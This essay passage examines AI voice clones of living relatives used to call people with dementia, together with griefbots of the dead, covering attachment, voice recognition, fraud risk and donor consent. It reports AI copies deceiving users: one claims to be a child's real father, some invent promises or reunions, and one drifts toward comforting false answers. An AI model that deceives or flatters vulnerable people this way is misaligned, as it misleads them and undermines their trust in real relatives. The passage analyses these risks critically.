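Lonely older people without dementia need a separate trial, which would be easier to run because they can consent for themselves, know that they are talking to an AI and report how they feel. Loneliness changes slowly, so it would make sense to assign each person to one voice for several months, with another group that gets no calls until the end. Researchers would need enough siblings, children, spouses and friends among the voice donors to test Noufi and Ravi's hypothesis. They should also continue the calls for a while after they stop paying participants to answer.

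## Attachment, confusion and contact with the real relative

Months of calls could cause harms that would not show up in an eight-week pilot. A recipient might depend on the agent, confuse its words with her daughter's, or hear from her daughter less often. She might also become easier to defraud. A child might obey a copy of a parent against the parent's wishes. Most of the evidence on these harms involves ordinary chatbots, strangers' voices or people without dementia, so much of it applies only loosely.

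### Attachment to the relative or to the agent

A mother who believes the agent is her son doesn't have to form a bond with it, because she already loves the person she thinks she is talking to. If she knows the call is artificial, the voice might still lead her to extend her affection for him to the agent. Or she might grow fond of the agent itself, as people do with chatbots that don't imitate anyone.

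The difference between confusion and attachment matters most when something goes wrong, such as the company closing. A mother who thinks the agent is her son will conclude that he has stopped ringing, and a call from him would help. A mother who is fond of the agent itself will have lost a companion, and her son may not be able to make up for that loss.

*Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* tests whether impressions of a person carry over to a character that speaks with a clone of that person's voice. Seventeen students rated their lecturer from memory, then rated an animated character twice, once with a clone of the lecturer's voice and once with a clone of a stranger's. With the lecturer's voice, their ratings of the character moved closer to their ratings of the lecturer on likability and agreeableness, but not on competence or the other personality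 traits. When 65 followers of two online content creators did the same, only their ratings of extraversion moved closer, and their ratings of trust did not. The researchers did not correct for testing so many traits, so these few results could be due to chance.

The effects may not be this weak when the voice belongs to a relative, though. Participants heard each voice for less than a minute, most of them were young, and none of the voices belonged to a relative. A mother who has known her child's voice for fifty years may react more strongly.

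*The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), an interview study of intimacy with chatbots, describes a woman who modelled her AI on a man she had a crush on and wrote into its instructions that he did not like her. When she asked whether she could be his girlfriend, it said no, and she found that difficult even though she had written the rule herself. She had set out to recreate him, so her case doesn't show how common this is, but it does show that feelings for a real person can carry over to a copy even when the user knows it is a copy.

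According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), users of the companion app Replika felt closer to it than to anyone except a family member, while ChatGPT users ranked ChatGPT below all their human relationships. Replika users had chosen an app that offers companionship, which may explain much of the difference. A cloned-relative agent also offers companionship, and it imitates a family member, the only kind of person Replika users felt closer to than they did to the app.

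### What the four-week trial found about dependence

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to type, talk to a neutral voice or talk to a more expressive one, and to have conversations that were personal, impersonal or on any topic. They measured emotional dependence by asking how much people felt they needed the chatbot and how much being without it upset them.

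For the same amount of daily use, people in both voice groups ended the month slightly less lonely and less dependent than those who typed. On a dependence scale from 1 to 5, the regression coefficients were −0.07 for the neutral voice and −0.11 for the expressive one. The advantage faded among people who talked for longer. Among people with long daily use, those using the neutral voice socialised less than those using text.

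In every group, people who used the chatbot more each day ended the study lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less, even after adjustment for their starting levels. Fang and colleagues randomly assigned the voice and topic but not how long people used the chatbot, so heavy use may have made people lonelier, or people who grew lonelier for other reasons may have used it more. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so the slight overall fall in socialising could have come from the holidays or the time of year.

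The participants were about 40 on average, nearly half had full-time jobs, and they knew they were using ChatGPT. They also used it very little, averaging 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged under 28. KindredMind's cheapest plan, at 200 minutes a month, would keep a recipient close to that average. A woman who rings thirty times a day for two minutes each time would spend an hour a day with the agent, more than twice as long as anyone in the trial. The trial is therefore mildly reassuring about short calls but provides little evidence about the families with the worst problem.

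The trial's measure of dependence would also be misleading for people with dementia. Even before KindredMind existed, Thomas's mother needed her daughter's voice and was upset without it, so she would have scored as dependent from the first day. A better measure would compare how she copes when nobody answers with how she coped before she had the agent.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a behavioural measure of attachment. After a month of conversations, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down, and let them either say goodbye to their AI or finish the study at once. Researchers could offer the same choice to a lonely older person who knows she is talking to an AI, but it would be cruel to offer it to a mother who thinks the voice is her son.

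Newer work with older adults has mostly tested companions that imitate nobody. *MeBo Leaves a Piece of You Behind* (Rahman, Nasri and colleagues, 2026) describes a voice companion that remembers people's stories and brings them up again. After one session, 20 older adults were in a better mood and felt more connected. One session is too short for dependence to develop, but Rahman and colleagues also review earlier studies that followed people's use of voice assistants for longer. Some people kept using them, some lost interest, and some used them heavily only after a slow start. A family that checks for dependence only in the first month would miss that last group.

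### Conflicting memories

Suppose an AI companion with Anna's cloned voice tells her mother, who has dementia, that Anna will bring the wedding photographs on Thursday. Anna arrives that day without them and says she never promised to bring them. Her mother correctly remembers what she heard, but people will assume the dementia has confused her. If Anna corrects her without first checking the companion's transcript, she teaches her mother to distrust an accurate memory.

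There is little direct evidence on how well people with dementia remember who told them something. *Processing of Self versus Non-Self in Alzheimer's Disease* describes a test in which people heard words in different voices and later said which voice had spoken each word. Three people with Alzheimer's did no better than chance, but neither did healthy people unless the voice had been their own, so the test was probably too hard to reveal much about the disease. A promise about wedding photographs is also far more memorable than a single word.

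### The right voice with the wrong manner

In Noufi and Ravi's pilot, the friction over identity concerned the voice rather than the agent's persona or memory. A clone of a brother's voice could fail because it doesn't sound quite like him, or because it sounds exactly like him but uses phrases he never uses, such as "That's wonderful to hear!"

Cloning can also change a voice in a consistent direction. Zhou, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) found in *Voice “Cloning” is Style Transfer* that listeners rated clones as warmer, more authoritative and more like customer service than the original voices. A gruff son's clone may therefore keep his accent but sound like a friendly customer service agent. His mother might find that upsetting, or she might like it, and then her real son could seem cold when he calls.

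Older recipients may be less likely to notice flaws in a cloned voice. *VoiceMorph* (2025) reports an experiment in which recordings of people's own voices were gradually altered until they no longer recognised themselves, and older participants tolerated more alteration. People hear their own voices partly through vibrations in their skulls, so the result may not apply to a daughter's voice. If it does, an imperfect clone would disturb older people less, but they would also find it harder to spot a fake.

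### How dementia affects voice recognition

All of this assumes that the recipient recognises the voice. In *Voice processing in dementia*, Hailstone, Ridgway and colleagues (2011) tested 22 people with Alzheimer's, 14 people with frontotemporal disease that had mainly damaged the temporal lobes, and 35 healthy people of similar age. They asked participants to identify 24 famous people by voice, then by face, and then by name.

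| Average number identified, out of 24 | From the voice | From the face | From the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 19.5 | 23.6 | 23.9 |
| Alzheimer's | 10.3 | 17.4 | 19.6 |
| Frontotemporal | 2.6 | 7.7 | 7.2 |

Part of the difficulty was finding words. When people with Alzheimer's could match a voice to one of several named photographs, they got 17.4 right. But on the easier task of judging whether a voice was familiar, the frontotemporal group scored 27.5 out of 48, when guessing would give 24. Scores varied widely within each group and were not related to how long people had been ill, so a family cannot infer from the stage of the disease whether a parent still recognises voices.

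Patients may well recognise a daughter's voice for longer than the famous voices in the test, because they have heard it for decades and care about it. Hailstone and colleagues also chose frontotemporal patients with damage in the area that matters most for recognising people, so the results do not show that Thomas's mother, whose illness is partly frontotemporal, fails to recognise her daughter.

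Some people lose the ability to recognize familiar voices. *Modality-Specific and Multimodal ‘Associative’ Forms of Face and Voice Recognition Disorders* reviews 22 published cases of damage to the front of the right temporal lobe, and at least 16 of those patients had severe trouble identifying familiar voices. Doctors tend to publish striking cases, so the proportion among all people with dementia is surely lower. Gainotti, Quaranta and Luzzi (2023), in *Apperceptive and Associative Forms of Phonagnosia*, distinguish people who cannot hear the differences between voices from people who can hear them but cannot tell whether they know a voice. Making the clone more accurate would not help either group recognize their relative's voice.

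Relatives may not realise that a person with dementia has trouble recognising their voices. *Defective Awareness of Person-Recognition Disorders Through Face, Voice and Name*, a pilot study of people with semantic dementia, found that carers had little awareness of problems with voice recognition, probably because everyday life rarely reveals them. For example, if a daughter's name appears on the screen when she rings and she says "Hi Mum, it's Anna", her mother doesn't have to recognise her voice.

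Before she pays for a clone, Anna could test whether her mother recognises her voice. She and a friend of about her age could each call from an unfamiliar number, say only "Hello, how are you today?", and see who her mother thinks is calling. If her mother greets both as Anna, or neither, there is little reason to copy Anna's voice. The people with Alzheimer's in Hailstone's study recognised names much better than voices, so hearing "This is Anna's helper" in any pleasant voice might reassure her mother just as well.

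### Suspicion of the real person

A mother who discovers that one of her daughter Anna's calls came from an AI agent has good reason to doubt the next one. The real Anna may then spend her calls proving who she is, and on the phone she can offer only her voice and memories, which the agent also has. If her mother forgets the discovery but stays uneasy, Anna won't know what she has to explain.

Neither *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* nor the abstract of Noufi and Ravi's pilot reports whether listeners later doubted that the voice's owner was really the one speaking to them. Researchers could easily measure this in a trial by asking recipients, after a call from the real relative, who had called and how sure they were.

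Families can lower the risk by giving the agent its own number and its own entry in the phone, such as "Anna's helper". KindredMind's usual arrangement, in which the agent answers under the caregiver's name, removes the one cue that doesn't depend on recognising a voice. A separate number weakens the illusion, but calls labelled "Anna" then always come from the real person.

### Whether relatives call and visit less

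If an AI companion keeps a mother content and tells her daughter so, both have less reason to call each other. But the daughter will probably be kinder when she does pick up the phone if she has slept and hasn't already answered the same question twenty times that day. The family could easily end up having fewer but better conversations.

The published accounts of KindredMind, Livana and A.I.ways Call describe how founders and relatives feel about contact but don't report the number of calls or visits. Noufi and Ravi's abstract reports how many calls participants made to the agent, but not how many they had with the people whose voices it used. Fang and colleagues measured chatbot users' own reports of how much they socialised, which cannot show whether a daughter visits less because software has taken over her calls.

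KindredMind already has a useful record, because the caregiver sets the hours when calls go to her and when they go to the agent. If Anna took calls from nine until six in January and only from five until six in June, the agent has displaced her, however devoted she feels. To measure patience, the company could record how long she stays on the line when she answers. Families often cut back as an illness gets worse and conversation gets harder, so comparing January with June alone would be misleading. Comparing subscribers with families on a waiting list would account for that.

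In a care home, the agent may take the place of staff instead. A home such as La Septfontoise, where Livana can occupy residents when it is short-staffed, should measure how long residents wait for help before and during the trial. If the wait rises from eight minutes to twenty, residents may seem calmer while getting worse care.

### Fraud and family passwords

*You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) staged a scam with seven pairs of relatives or friends. One person in each pair lent their voice for cloning, and the other received a call in that voice from what looked like a trusted number. The cloned voice and trusted number together were highly persuasive, and participants thought the scam would work especially well with a family emergency, such as a grandchild under arrest.

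People used to a synthetic family voice could be even easier to defraud, because they have learned not to worry when their daughter sounds slightly odd, and oddness is one of the few clues to a fraud. But if ordinary people already believe a cloned voice, being used to one may make little difference. The staged scam did not compare people who were used to a clone with people who were not, so it cannot settle the question. The clearer danger is that the service stores what a fraudster needs: the voice, the names of the grandchildren and the fact that Caden is away camping.

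The participants in the staged scam saw no ready defence except a family password. A person using one has to remember it exists, think to ask for it while frightened, and know the right answer. Someone with dementia may fail at any of these steps. She may also give the password to anyone who asks in her daughter's voice, or mention it to the agent, which puts it in a transcript.

A password can still protect her money if somebody else has to ask for the password. A son who manages her account, or a care-home manager who holds her bank card, can refuse to act on any phone request without it. A low withdrawal limit works even if everyone forgets the password. Blocking unknown callers stops many scams, but not one that imitates Anna's number.

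Families shouldn't rely on someone with dementia to report a theft. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *AI Companions*, a guide for older adults, says that only one in ten cases of financial exploitation comes to light, because victims feel embarrassed and blame themselves. A woman with dementia may also forget the call. A relative should therefore read her bank statements, and that relative should not be the only person with access to her money.

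### When a parent's copy gives the wrong advice

The travelling mother was amused when her chatbot helped her son argue with her. She would have had less reason to be amused if he had asked it whether he could go to the coffee shop and it had said yes, because he would then have had permission from something she had told him to consult.

Children already go to whichever parent is more likely to agree, but parents can check with each other. If nobody checks what an AI copy of a parent says, a child can get permission from it without the parent knowing. The copy also goes out of date, because a mother's messages to a twelve-year-old are a poor guide to what she would allow at fifteen. When she overrules it, a teenager will see a software error, but a six-year-old who heard her voice say yes may decide that she doesn't keep her promises.

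The risk is more serious when the companion gives advice about safety. A child who asks it whether he can take another painkiller is less likely to check the answer if it comes in his mother's voice. His real mother would also have noticed that he looked ill.

The closest evidence on attachment in children concerns AI in general. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 Chinese minors, in which over 20% said they only wanted to chat with AI and not with real people. Some of them may have been avoiding people already, so the survey doesn't show that AI caused this preference. Wang Zhechen, a psychology researcher at Fudan University, told Xinhua that children and older adults attach to AI more easily because it is always available, endlessly patient and compliant. If Wang is right, a copy of a parent will be weakest at telling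 a child no, which children need their parents to do.

Parents who make a copy anyway should bar it from giving permission or medical advice, and have it send the child to a real adult for both. They should also tell the child whether they read the conversations. A teenager who confides in the copy because he thinks it is private, then learns that his parents read what he said, will stop confiding in it and perhaps in his mother too.

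### Signs to watch for

Pennsylvania's guide lists warning signs for older adults who use AI companions, including withdrawal from friends and family, loss of interest in hobbies, changes of mood, and a preference for AI over people. Dementia itself can cause the first three. Before the first call, a family should therefore write down how often the recipient gets upset and how often they phone or see other people, so that later changes can be measured against this record. Some signs more specific to a cloned relative would justify immediate action.

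| Sign | What it would justify |
|---|---|
| She mentions a promise or news that no relative gave her | Check the transcript before correcting her, keep the promise if possible, and tighten the rules. Stop the calls if it happens again. |
| She asks who is speaking, or says the caller sounds strange | Tell her the truth and switch to an openly artificial voice. |
| She doubts the real relative on the phone | Stop using the clone at once, and have the relative visit in person. |
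| She turns down real calls or visits because she has "already talked to Anna" | Cut the agent's hours, starting with the times when Anna is free. |
| She rings more each week, or copes worse when nobody answers | Look for pain, infection or changes in medication first, then reduce the calls gradually. |
| The relative's available hours or visits keep falling | Agree on a minimum amount of real contact, with someone outside the arrangement to check it. |
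| She makes unusual withdrawals or buys gift cards | Call the bank and the local adult protection service the same day, and secure the agent's account. |
| A child quotes the copy against a parent, or takes every worry to it first | Read the conversations together, and limit the copy to harmless topics or switch it off. |

If the cause of a change is unclear, the family can pause the agent for a week or two, have relatives or staff take the calls, and see whether the change reverses. They should not do this during an illness or a move, when many other things could explain the result. Someone other than the arranger should keep the notes, because the arranger has a personal interest in keeping the agent.

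## What services that imitate the dead have shown

Cloned-relative agents are too new for anyone to know the effects of years of calls. People have talked with imitations of the dead for longer, using much the same technology. *Generative Ghosts* (Morris and Brubaker, 2024) calls an agent that acts for a living person a "generative clone" and defines a "generative ghost" as a generative clone of someone who has died. Some companies sell both. Super Brain, a Chinese company known for its avatars of the dead, also copies living parents who cannot spend time with their children, as Walsh (2023) reported for AFP.

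Unlike the dead, a living relative can agree to be copied, correct the copy and still visit in person. Correction matters because a copy can invent things about the person. The news site Sixth Tone describes how the journalist Liz Jones talked to an AI version of her late mother, which said it had been afraid of Jones's father. Jones was certain this was untrue, though she could no longer ask her mother, and it disturbed her that such inventions could make people doubt their own memories.

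Griefbot users tend to know that the person the bot imitates is dead, and many built the copy themselves. A woman with dementia who hears her daughter's cloned voice may not know that a copy exists. The closest precedents are therefore the few cases where a family hid both the death and the copy from the user.

### A son who is always working away

In April 2026 a story from Shandong province spread across Chinese social media and then abroad. Yan reported in the South China Morning Post article *China family creates AI clone to comfort elderly mum* that a woman in her eighties was having regular video calls with an AI copy of her only child. He had died in a road accident in early 2025, and his family had not told her because she had heart disease and they feared the shock would be too much for her. Their fear had some basis, since heart attacks are more common in the weeks after a bereavement.

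Tangermann's *Mother Reportedly Doesn’t Know Her Son Died* reports that the dead man's son arranged for an AI copy of him. The son gave photographs, videos and recordings to Zhang Zewei, the founder of Super Brain. Republic World's *‘I Miss You So Much’* adds that the copy speaks the dead man's dialect and imitates his gestures.

On the calls, the mother urges her son to eat well and wear warm clothes. She asks him to ring more often and says how sorry she is that she can't see him in person. The copy replies that he is working in another city and is too busy to talk for long. It tells her, "When I have made enough money, I will return home", and says he will look after her then.

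Zhang joked to the Chinese outlet Litchi News that he is in the business of "deceiving people's emotions", and said the aim is to comfort the living. In *Grief meets AI with lifelike avatars* (2026), an AFP report in The Star, he describes the calls as a "well-intentioned lie".

Yan and Republic World describe the calls as still going on, but the case is probably older. CGTN, China's international state broadcaster, reports what is almost certainly the same story, with an only son killed in a car accident, a mother of about 80 in Shandong with a bad heart, and the same promise to come home. It says that Zhang first posted the video in July 2023 and that the mother has since died. Zhang also filmed himself making the call, and software laid the dead man's face and voice over his own. He said he had not been prepared to hear the word "mom". Tangermann could not find the Litchi News original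 or verify Zhang's claims.

If CGTN is right that a person chose the son's words, the case shows only that a copied face and voice on a screen can convince a mother, not that a language model can play a relative convincingly. Reports that the calls were daily would also be harder to believe. Sixth Tone's *Grieving in the Age of AI* puts Zhang's price at 200 yuan a call, on top of the cost of making the copy, so a year of daily calls would cost 73,000 yuan, or about US$10,000.

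Readers may confuse this case with two similar ones, in which a person performed as the dead relative. In *Grieving in the Age of AI*, a man named Yang pays Zhang to play his dead uncle on video calls to his 90-year-old grandmother. Yang told Zhang to say little, because a long conversation might make her suspicious, and his relatives stayed away in case they cried. Lu's *China man uses deepfake technology to disguise himself as late father* describes a grandson in Liaoning province who played his dead father in videos for a 91-year-old woman who thought her son was in hospital in Beijing.

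Zhang's customers also use such calls to hide that a relative is in prison. That relative is alive, like the person a cloned-relative agent imitates, and could one day explain the absence himself.

A hashtag about the Shandong video drew more than 90 million views on Weibo, according to The Star. Some commenters found the calls compassionate and said they would want the same for their own parents. Others accused Zhang of profiting from the family's misfortune, or warned that the mother would be hurt more if she ever learned the truth. In the newspaper column *Artificial goodbyes*, Pinugu objected that the son had not agreed to be copied and the mother had not agreed to be deceived.

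Lying to spare elderly relatives is an old practice, though, and The Week's *Why deepfakes of dead loved ones are big business in China* describes it as "pretty common" in Chinese families. The copy makes the lie harder to end, because it must give a new reason for the dead son not coming home each time his mother asks. In this case the copy said he was working, so his mother was left thinking that he put earning money ahead of seeing her. A living son whose clone promises a visit can still make that visit.

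Nobody reports that the Shandong mother had dementia, so the usual defence of therapeutic lies does not obviously apply to her. Super Brain's safeguards don't cover her either, because they screen the client, who was her grandson, although she was the person at risk. According to China Daily (2025), Zhang's clients must sign legal documents, prove their kinship with the dead person, and pass background checks and a psychological evaluation. He once refused a mother in Shanghai who wanted a copy of her daughter.

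### Copied while still alive

Consent is much clearer when people arrange their own copies. Michael Bommer, a German entrepreneur dying of colon cancer, had his made after his wife Anett said she would miss being able to ask him questions. Grieshaber and Hadero visited the couple when he expected to live only a few more weeks (*Mourners can now speak to AI versions of dead friends and relatives*, 2024). Bommer was the first client of Eternos, a company run by his friend Robert LoCascio. Eternos charges $15,000, records a person speaking 300 phrases, and then takes two days to compute the voice. Bommer kept adding sentences in German afterward so that the copy would also capture his moods.

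He tested the copy by pretending to be his wife, Anett, and asking about their first date. It answered warmly that they had met online. He could judge that answer, which nobody can do for a copy made after death. He told Anett to think of the copy as something in a drawer that she could take out if she needed it. She was less sure, and imagined herself on the sofa with one of his old sweaters. She could choose not to use the copy, a choice that someone who gets a call under her daughter's name doesn't have.

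In the Gowin family of Pennsylvania, a son already talks with a copy of his living father. Melissa Gowin had a stroke when she gave birth to twins in 2019, and doctors told her she had two years to live. Four months later her husband Jason, a comedian, learned that he had cancer. They made copies of themselves with You, Only Virtual, a company that sells avatars for use after death, but both survived. *AI Chatbots Let People Keep Dead Loved Ones Alive. Should They?* reports that about five years later their eldest son, Jayce, who is ten, talks to "Robo-Dad" a few times a week, sometimes to ask for Minecraft cheats. When Jason is performing, it tells Jayce bedtime stories in his father's voice.

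The copy has made mistakes. Early on, Jayce asked whether it was his real dad and it said yes, so his parents told it not to claim that. It has got his age wrong by four years. It once used a lewd joke from Jason's stand-up material, which Jason had uploaded himself. But when Jayce said he wanted to cheat on an assignment, it told him he was clever enough not to need to.

Robo-Dad fits the definition of a cloned-relative agent, and the family shows why a living donor is valuable, because Jason can hear that a joke is wrong for a ten-year-old and Jayce can compare the copy with his real father. One family that receives the service free cannot show how it affects children in general. Still, Jayce doesn't remember much of life before Robo-Dad, and he says something about it that children don't usually believe about a parent's voicemail greeting: "You know that he'll always be there whenever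 you want him."

### What griefbot users report

Most research on griefbots before 2026 consisted of ethical argument and surveys of people who had never used one. Two newer studies are based on responses from griefbot users.

Manning, Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Conversations with the Dead*, gave 16 bereaved people about 20 minutes each with two versions of someone they had lost. One version spoke as the dead person ("I miss you"), and the other spoke about them, like a family archivist. Participants typed in a Zoom chat and did not hear a cloned voice. A researcher with the camera off pasted each message into GPT-4, checked the answer and sent it back, which took 60 to 90 seconds.

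Participants mostly preferred the version that spoke as the dead person because it felt more immediate, though they also feared relying on it too much. They forgave factual errors if the tone was right. All 16 said they would use such a system again, according to Ifeng's *和已故的人“再说一次话”* (2026), which also quotes Manning as saying that he had expected people to find it creepy and was completely wrong.

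Many participants still talked to the archivist as though it were the dead person. Families who hope that an honest label will prevent confusion may therefore be disappointed. If people without dementia ignore the difference between a grandmother and somebody describing her, a woman with dementia may well hear "This is Anna's helper" and keep talking as though to Anna.

The sample limits what anyone can conclude about grief. Ten of the 16 participants chose a grandparent, nobody chose a spouse or a child, and only two had lost the person within the past year. Someone widowed within the past month might react very differently.

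Li and Lan (2026), in *Remember You*, interviewed 26 people in China who had used a griefbot for at least a month, some for two years. They were aged 17 to 40, and 20 were women. Several described relief. One felt guilty for having once thought that her suffering grandmother might be better off dead, and she felt that the copy forgave her. Another called her bot a crutch. Many worried about depending on it, and the bot's mistakes tended to remind users that it was a bot.

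The participants also altered the portrayal of their relatives by choosing what to include, leaving out family shame, and correcting answers that didn't sound right. Over time the dead person's faults faded, and some users began to mix memories of the bot with memories of the relative. One man attributed his AI uncle's lapses of memory to old age. A mother could likewise excuse the lapses of her daughter's clone by deciding that Anna must be tired. But the real Anna still visits and still has her faults, which makes it harder for an idealised version to replace her.

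Neither study measured grief before and after, and neither had a comparison group. Li and Lan also recruited on social media among people who discuss digital mourning, so they probably missed people who tried a bot once and hated it. Families who think griefbots heal and critics who think they prolong grief both go beyond the evidence. *The Ethics of ‘Deathbots’* gives a reason for the critics' worry. Grieving people move between acknowledging a loss and denying it, and a bot that keeps the dead person present could disturb that process. A mother who talks to an AI clone of her living daughter has no death to accept, so this danger begins only if the daughter dies.

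People also use griefbots much less than ten times a day. City News Service's *In China, AI brings the dead 'back,' raises questions for the living* (2026) reports that most of Super Brain's more than 1,000 client families use the copy on holidays and anniversaries, or when they suddenly miss the person. 黄 (2026), in *AI“复活”父亲后，一对东亚父子的赛博和解*, describes a student who made an AI copy of his dead father, greeted it, and then did not speak to it again for more than three months. Heavy use by someone who cannot remember the last call remains untested.

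### A dying mother's copy for her child

In *Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars* (2024), Tomasz Hollanek and Katarzyna Nowaczyk-Basińska of the University of Cambridge use invented companies to examine services that imitate the dead. In one scenario, a terminally ill mother leaves a copy of herself to help her eight-year-old son through his grief. The copy helps at first, but as it adapts to what the boy seems to need, its answers become confusing, and it begins to suggest that he will soon see her in person.

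A copy can give a child false answers even when it is working properly. If a boy keeps asking when his mother is coming back, a system that adjusts to his reactions will drift towards an answer that cheers him up, such as "soon". Robo-Dad made a milder error of the same kind when it told Jayce it was his real father, and his parents caught it.

In another of their scenarios, a granddaughter's copy of her grandmother starts recommending a food delivery service once a free trial of the premium version ends. She wants to switch it off respectfully, but the company provides no way to do so. In the last scenario, a father secretly pays for a copy of himself to run for twenty years. After his funeral, one of his children ignores the copy's messages but keeps getting them, while the other talks to it until she is exhausted. Neither can cancel the contract their father signed.

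Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska propose that a company should need consent from both the person it copies and the person who will talk with the copy. They also recommend that users always be able to tell they are talking to an AI, and that only adults have access. They want companies to offer a dignified way to retire a copy, perhaps with a digital funeral.

For cloned relatives, the most important proposal is to require consent from both the person imitated and the person who talks to the imitation. Anna can agree to lend her voice, but her mother would also have to agree to talk to the clone. This principle would rule out the Shandong calls because neither person consented.

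The age limit is harder to accept without changes. Dying parents have long left letters and videos for their children, and few people want to forbid it. Under such a rule, if Jason Gowin died, Jayce would lose Robo-Dad in the same week as his father. But Robo-Dad, unlike a letter, could invent a reunion. A reasonable compromise would let a child keep messages whose every word the parent chose, such as the speeches Jason and Melissa have already uploaded for graduations and weddings they might miss. The open-ended conversation would end gradually, with the surviving parent present.

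### When the voice donor dies

After a family sets up a clone for an ailing mother, the daughter it imitates may unexpectedly die first, since people in their fifties and sixties also have strokes and car accidents. Suppose Anna dies one afternoon, and her mother, who has dementia, rings that evening as usual. The agent answers in Anna's voice and may mention that Anna is coming on Sunday, because the visit is still in its file.

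After Anna's death, her clone has become what Morris and Brubaker call a ghost, though nobody decided that it should. Her brother may not know the password. If her mother mentions a fall, the alert still goes to Anna's phone. The voice continues until Anna's bank stops her card, perhaps weeks later, so nobody chooses when it ends.

Whatever the family eventually decides, someone should pause Anna's voice that same day, redirect the alerts, and have a person or an openly artificial assistant take the calls. The family then has four options.

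Stopping the voice for good is the simplest option. It ends the false promises and spares Anna's children from knowing that their grandmother is chatting with their dead mother in the next room. But if nobody explains the change to Anna's mother, she will think that Anna has stopped answering. She would also lose her main source of reassurance in the week when her family is least able to replace it, so stopping is kind only if someone else is there to answer her.

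Telling the mother that her child, Anna, has died recognizes her as a bereaved parent. She may want to go to the funeral, and she can cry with others who are grieving. Because the sadness can outlast her memory of the news, someone who can stay with her should tell her in person, and nobody should tell her again each time she asks. The family also has to stop using the clone once she is told. If she learns at noon that Anna is dead and reaches the clone by phone at three, she will conclude that her family played a cruel trick on her or that Anna is alive.

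The agent can first stop claiming to be Anna and become a helper, then change to another voice soon afterwards. The mother keeps a friendly caller throughout, and the family can tell her about the death when they think she is ready. This works better than fading out, in which the agent takes fewer and shorter calls each week until the mother stops asking. Fading out sounds gentler, but the agent would have to explain why Anna has less and less time, and the mother would wrongly feel that her daughter was slowly rejecting her.

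**Carrying on** is what the Shandong family did. It spares the mother the news, and some families will reasonably choose it for a woman with severe dementia who has only days or weeks to live. Over a longer period it gets worse. The son in Shandong supposedly worked in another province, so his absence was believable, but a daughter who used to visit nearly every day would need an excuse every day. Nowaczyk-Basińska told Science News that griefbots create an illusion "as if death didn't occur". Most users can see through it, but this mother could not.

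For most recipients, the family should stop the voice, keep answering the phone and tell her about her child's death at least once if she can understand. A relative should tell a lonely recipient without dementia straight away, because nothing about her condition excuses hiding the death from her. If she has always known that the voice was artificial, she might ask to keep it as an ordinary griefbot. The choice would be hers, provided Anna had agreed.

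Anna can spare them much of this by deciding while she is well. She could give a second person full access to the account and ask the company to pause the voice automatically if she misses a monthly check-in. She should also write down whether her voice may be used after her death, for whom and for how long. Eternos treats a person's AI as property that relatives can inherit, so they could control it without necessarily knowing what the person wanted.

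The company running a companion may close while the relative it imitates is still alive. StoryFile, which lets people question prerecorded videos of a relative, filed for bankruptcy owing about $4.5 million, according to Grieshaber and Hadero, and began building a system to give families their material if it closed. The recordings would still be worth having, but an agent that answers the phone needs someone to keep it running. Melissa Lunardini, who trains grief counsellors in these tools, warns that losing a griefbot may feel like "losing that person twice".

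## What the relative agrees to

A family that wants to copy a living relative can ask her first, unlike the maker of a griefbot, but she may misunderstand what she is agreeing to. She may imagine something like an audiobook, whereas the agent will make up sentences she has never seen and say them to someone who may believe they are her words.

Some people strongly object to a cloned voice saying things its owner never said. Boston Children's Hospital's *Guiding Principles on Voice Cloning and Integration into Augmentative Communication Technologies* (2026) includes comments from people with ALS, a disease that gradually takes away speech, and from their families. One commenter was content to preserve recorded statements, like photographs, but compared new sentences in the same voice to photoshopped pictures. Another wrote, "I don't want messages created in my voice that I never really said".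 A third liked the idea and expected the family to have lots of laughs with the clone.

A donor can't learn from a description of the service which of these people she resembles, so she has to hear the clone. The test call that Thomas recommends to customers is also a good way to inform donors. She should ask what her mother would ask on a bad day, such as "Why did you put me in here?" or "Can I come and live with you?", and listen to her own voice answer. She should do this before she agrees, so that she can still refuse if she can't stand the answers.

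### How people feel about being copied

Most research on this has asked people to imagine a clone. In 2023 Patrick Yung Kang Lee, Dongwook Yoon and two colleagues showed 20 people eight invented scenarios involving AI clones. The team wrote in The Conversation that participants feared that someone would misuse their clone, that it would replace them, and that being copied would make them feel less unique. They also worried that people who knew them would get a false picture of them from the clone or grow too attached to it. That last worry is closest to a voice donor's situation.

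In *Social Media Clones*, Liu, Shirvani and colleagues (2025) interviewed 32 social media users. They built a chatbot of each of six participants from that person's conversations, had three of the person's friends talk to it, and then let the person read the logs. They found that people tend to behave more like their clones to avoid a mismatch. If the same happens in families, a daughter who hoped a clone would spare her the strain of repeated calls may feel she has to sound as delighted by the twentieth call as her tireless clone does.

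*Beyond Authenticity*, a 2026 workshop paper by Li, Wu and colleagues, is the study closest to family life. Five researchers who live far from their families each spent about half an hour talking with a video avatar that had the lead author's face and voice, and discussing how they might use one themselves. They were comfortable letting an avatar handle everyday chat, but not conflicts or serious family matters. One wanted the avatar to "report good news and hide bad news", and another objected to it "saying things I wouldn't say". These wishes conflict, because an avatar that hides bad news will quite often say things the person it copies wouldn't. Participants also felt that people would still hold that person responsible. These are only five researchers' views, and no parents took part.

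Whether it is fair to blame the donor for what the clone says depends on how much control she has over it. A shop owner should usually honour a price his assistant quotes, because he put the assistant behind the counter and customers can't check it. A daughter who writes the clone's rules and reads its transcripts is in a similar position. If it promises a visit on Sunday, she should go if she reasonably can, or explain why she can't. It is less fair to blame a brother who only sent in a recording and never sees what the clone says.

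### What the agreement should settle

KindredMind treats the recording session itself as the donor's consent, as Thomas told UsAgainstAlzheimer's. That is reasonable when the donor also holds the account and controls the agent. If a sister opens the account and her brother supplies the voice, they need a written agreement. Boston Children's wrote its checklist for patients who are losing their speech, but most of its questions also apply to families.

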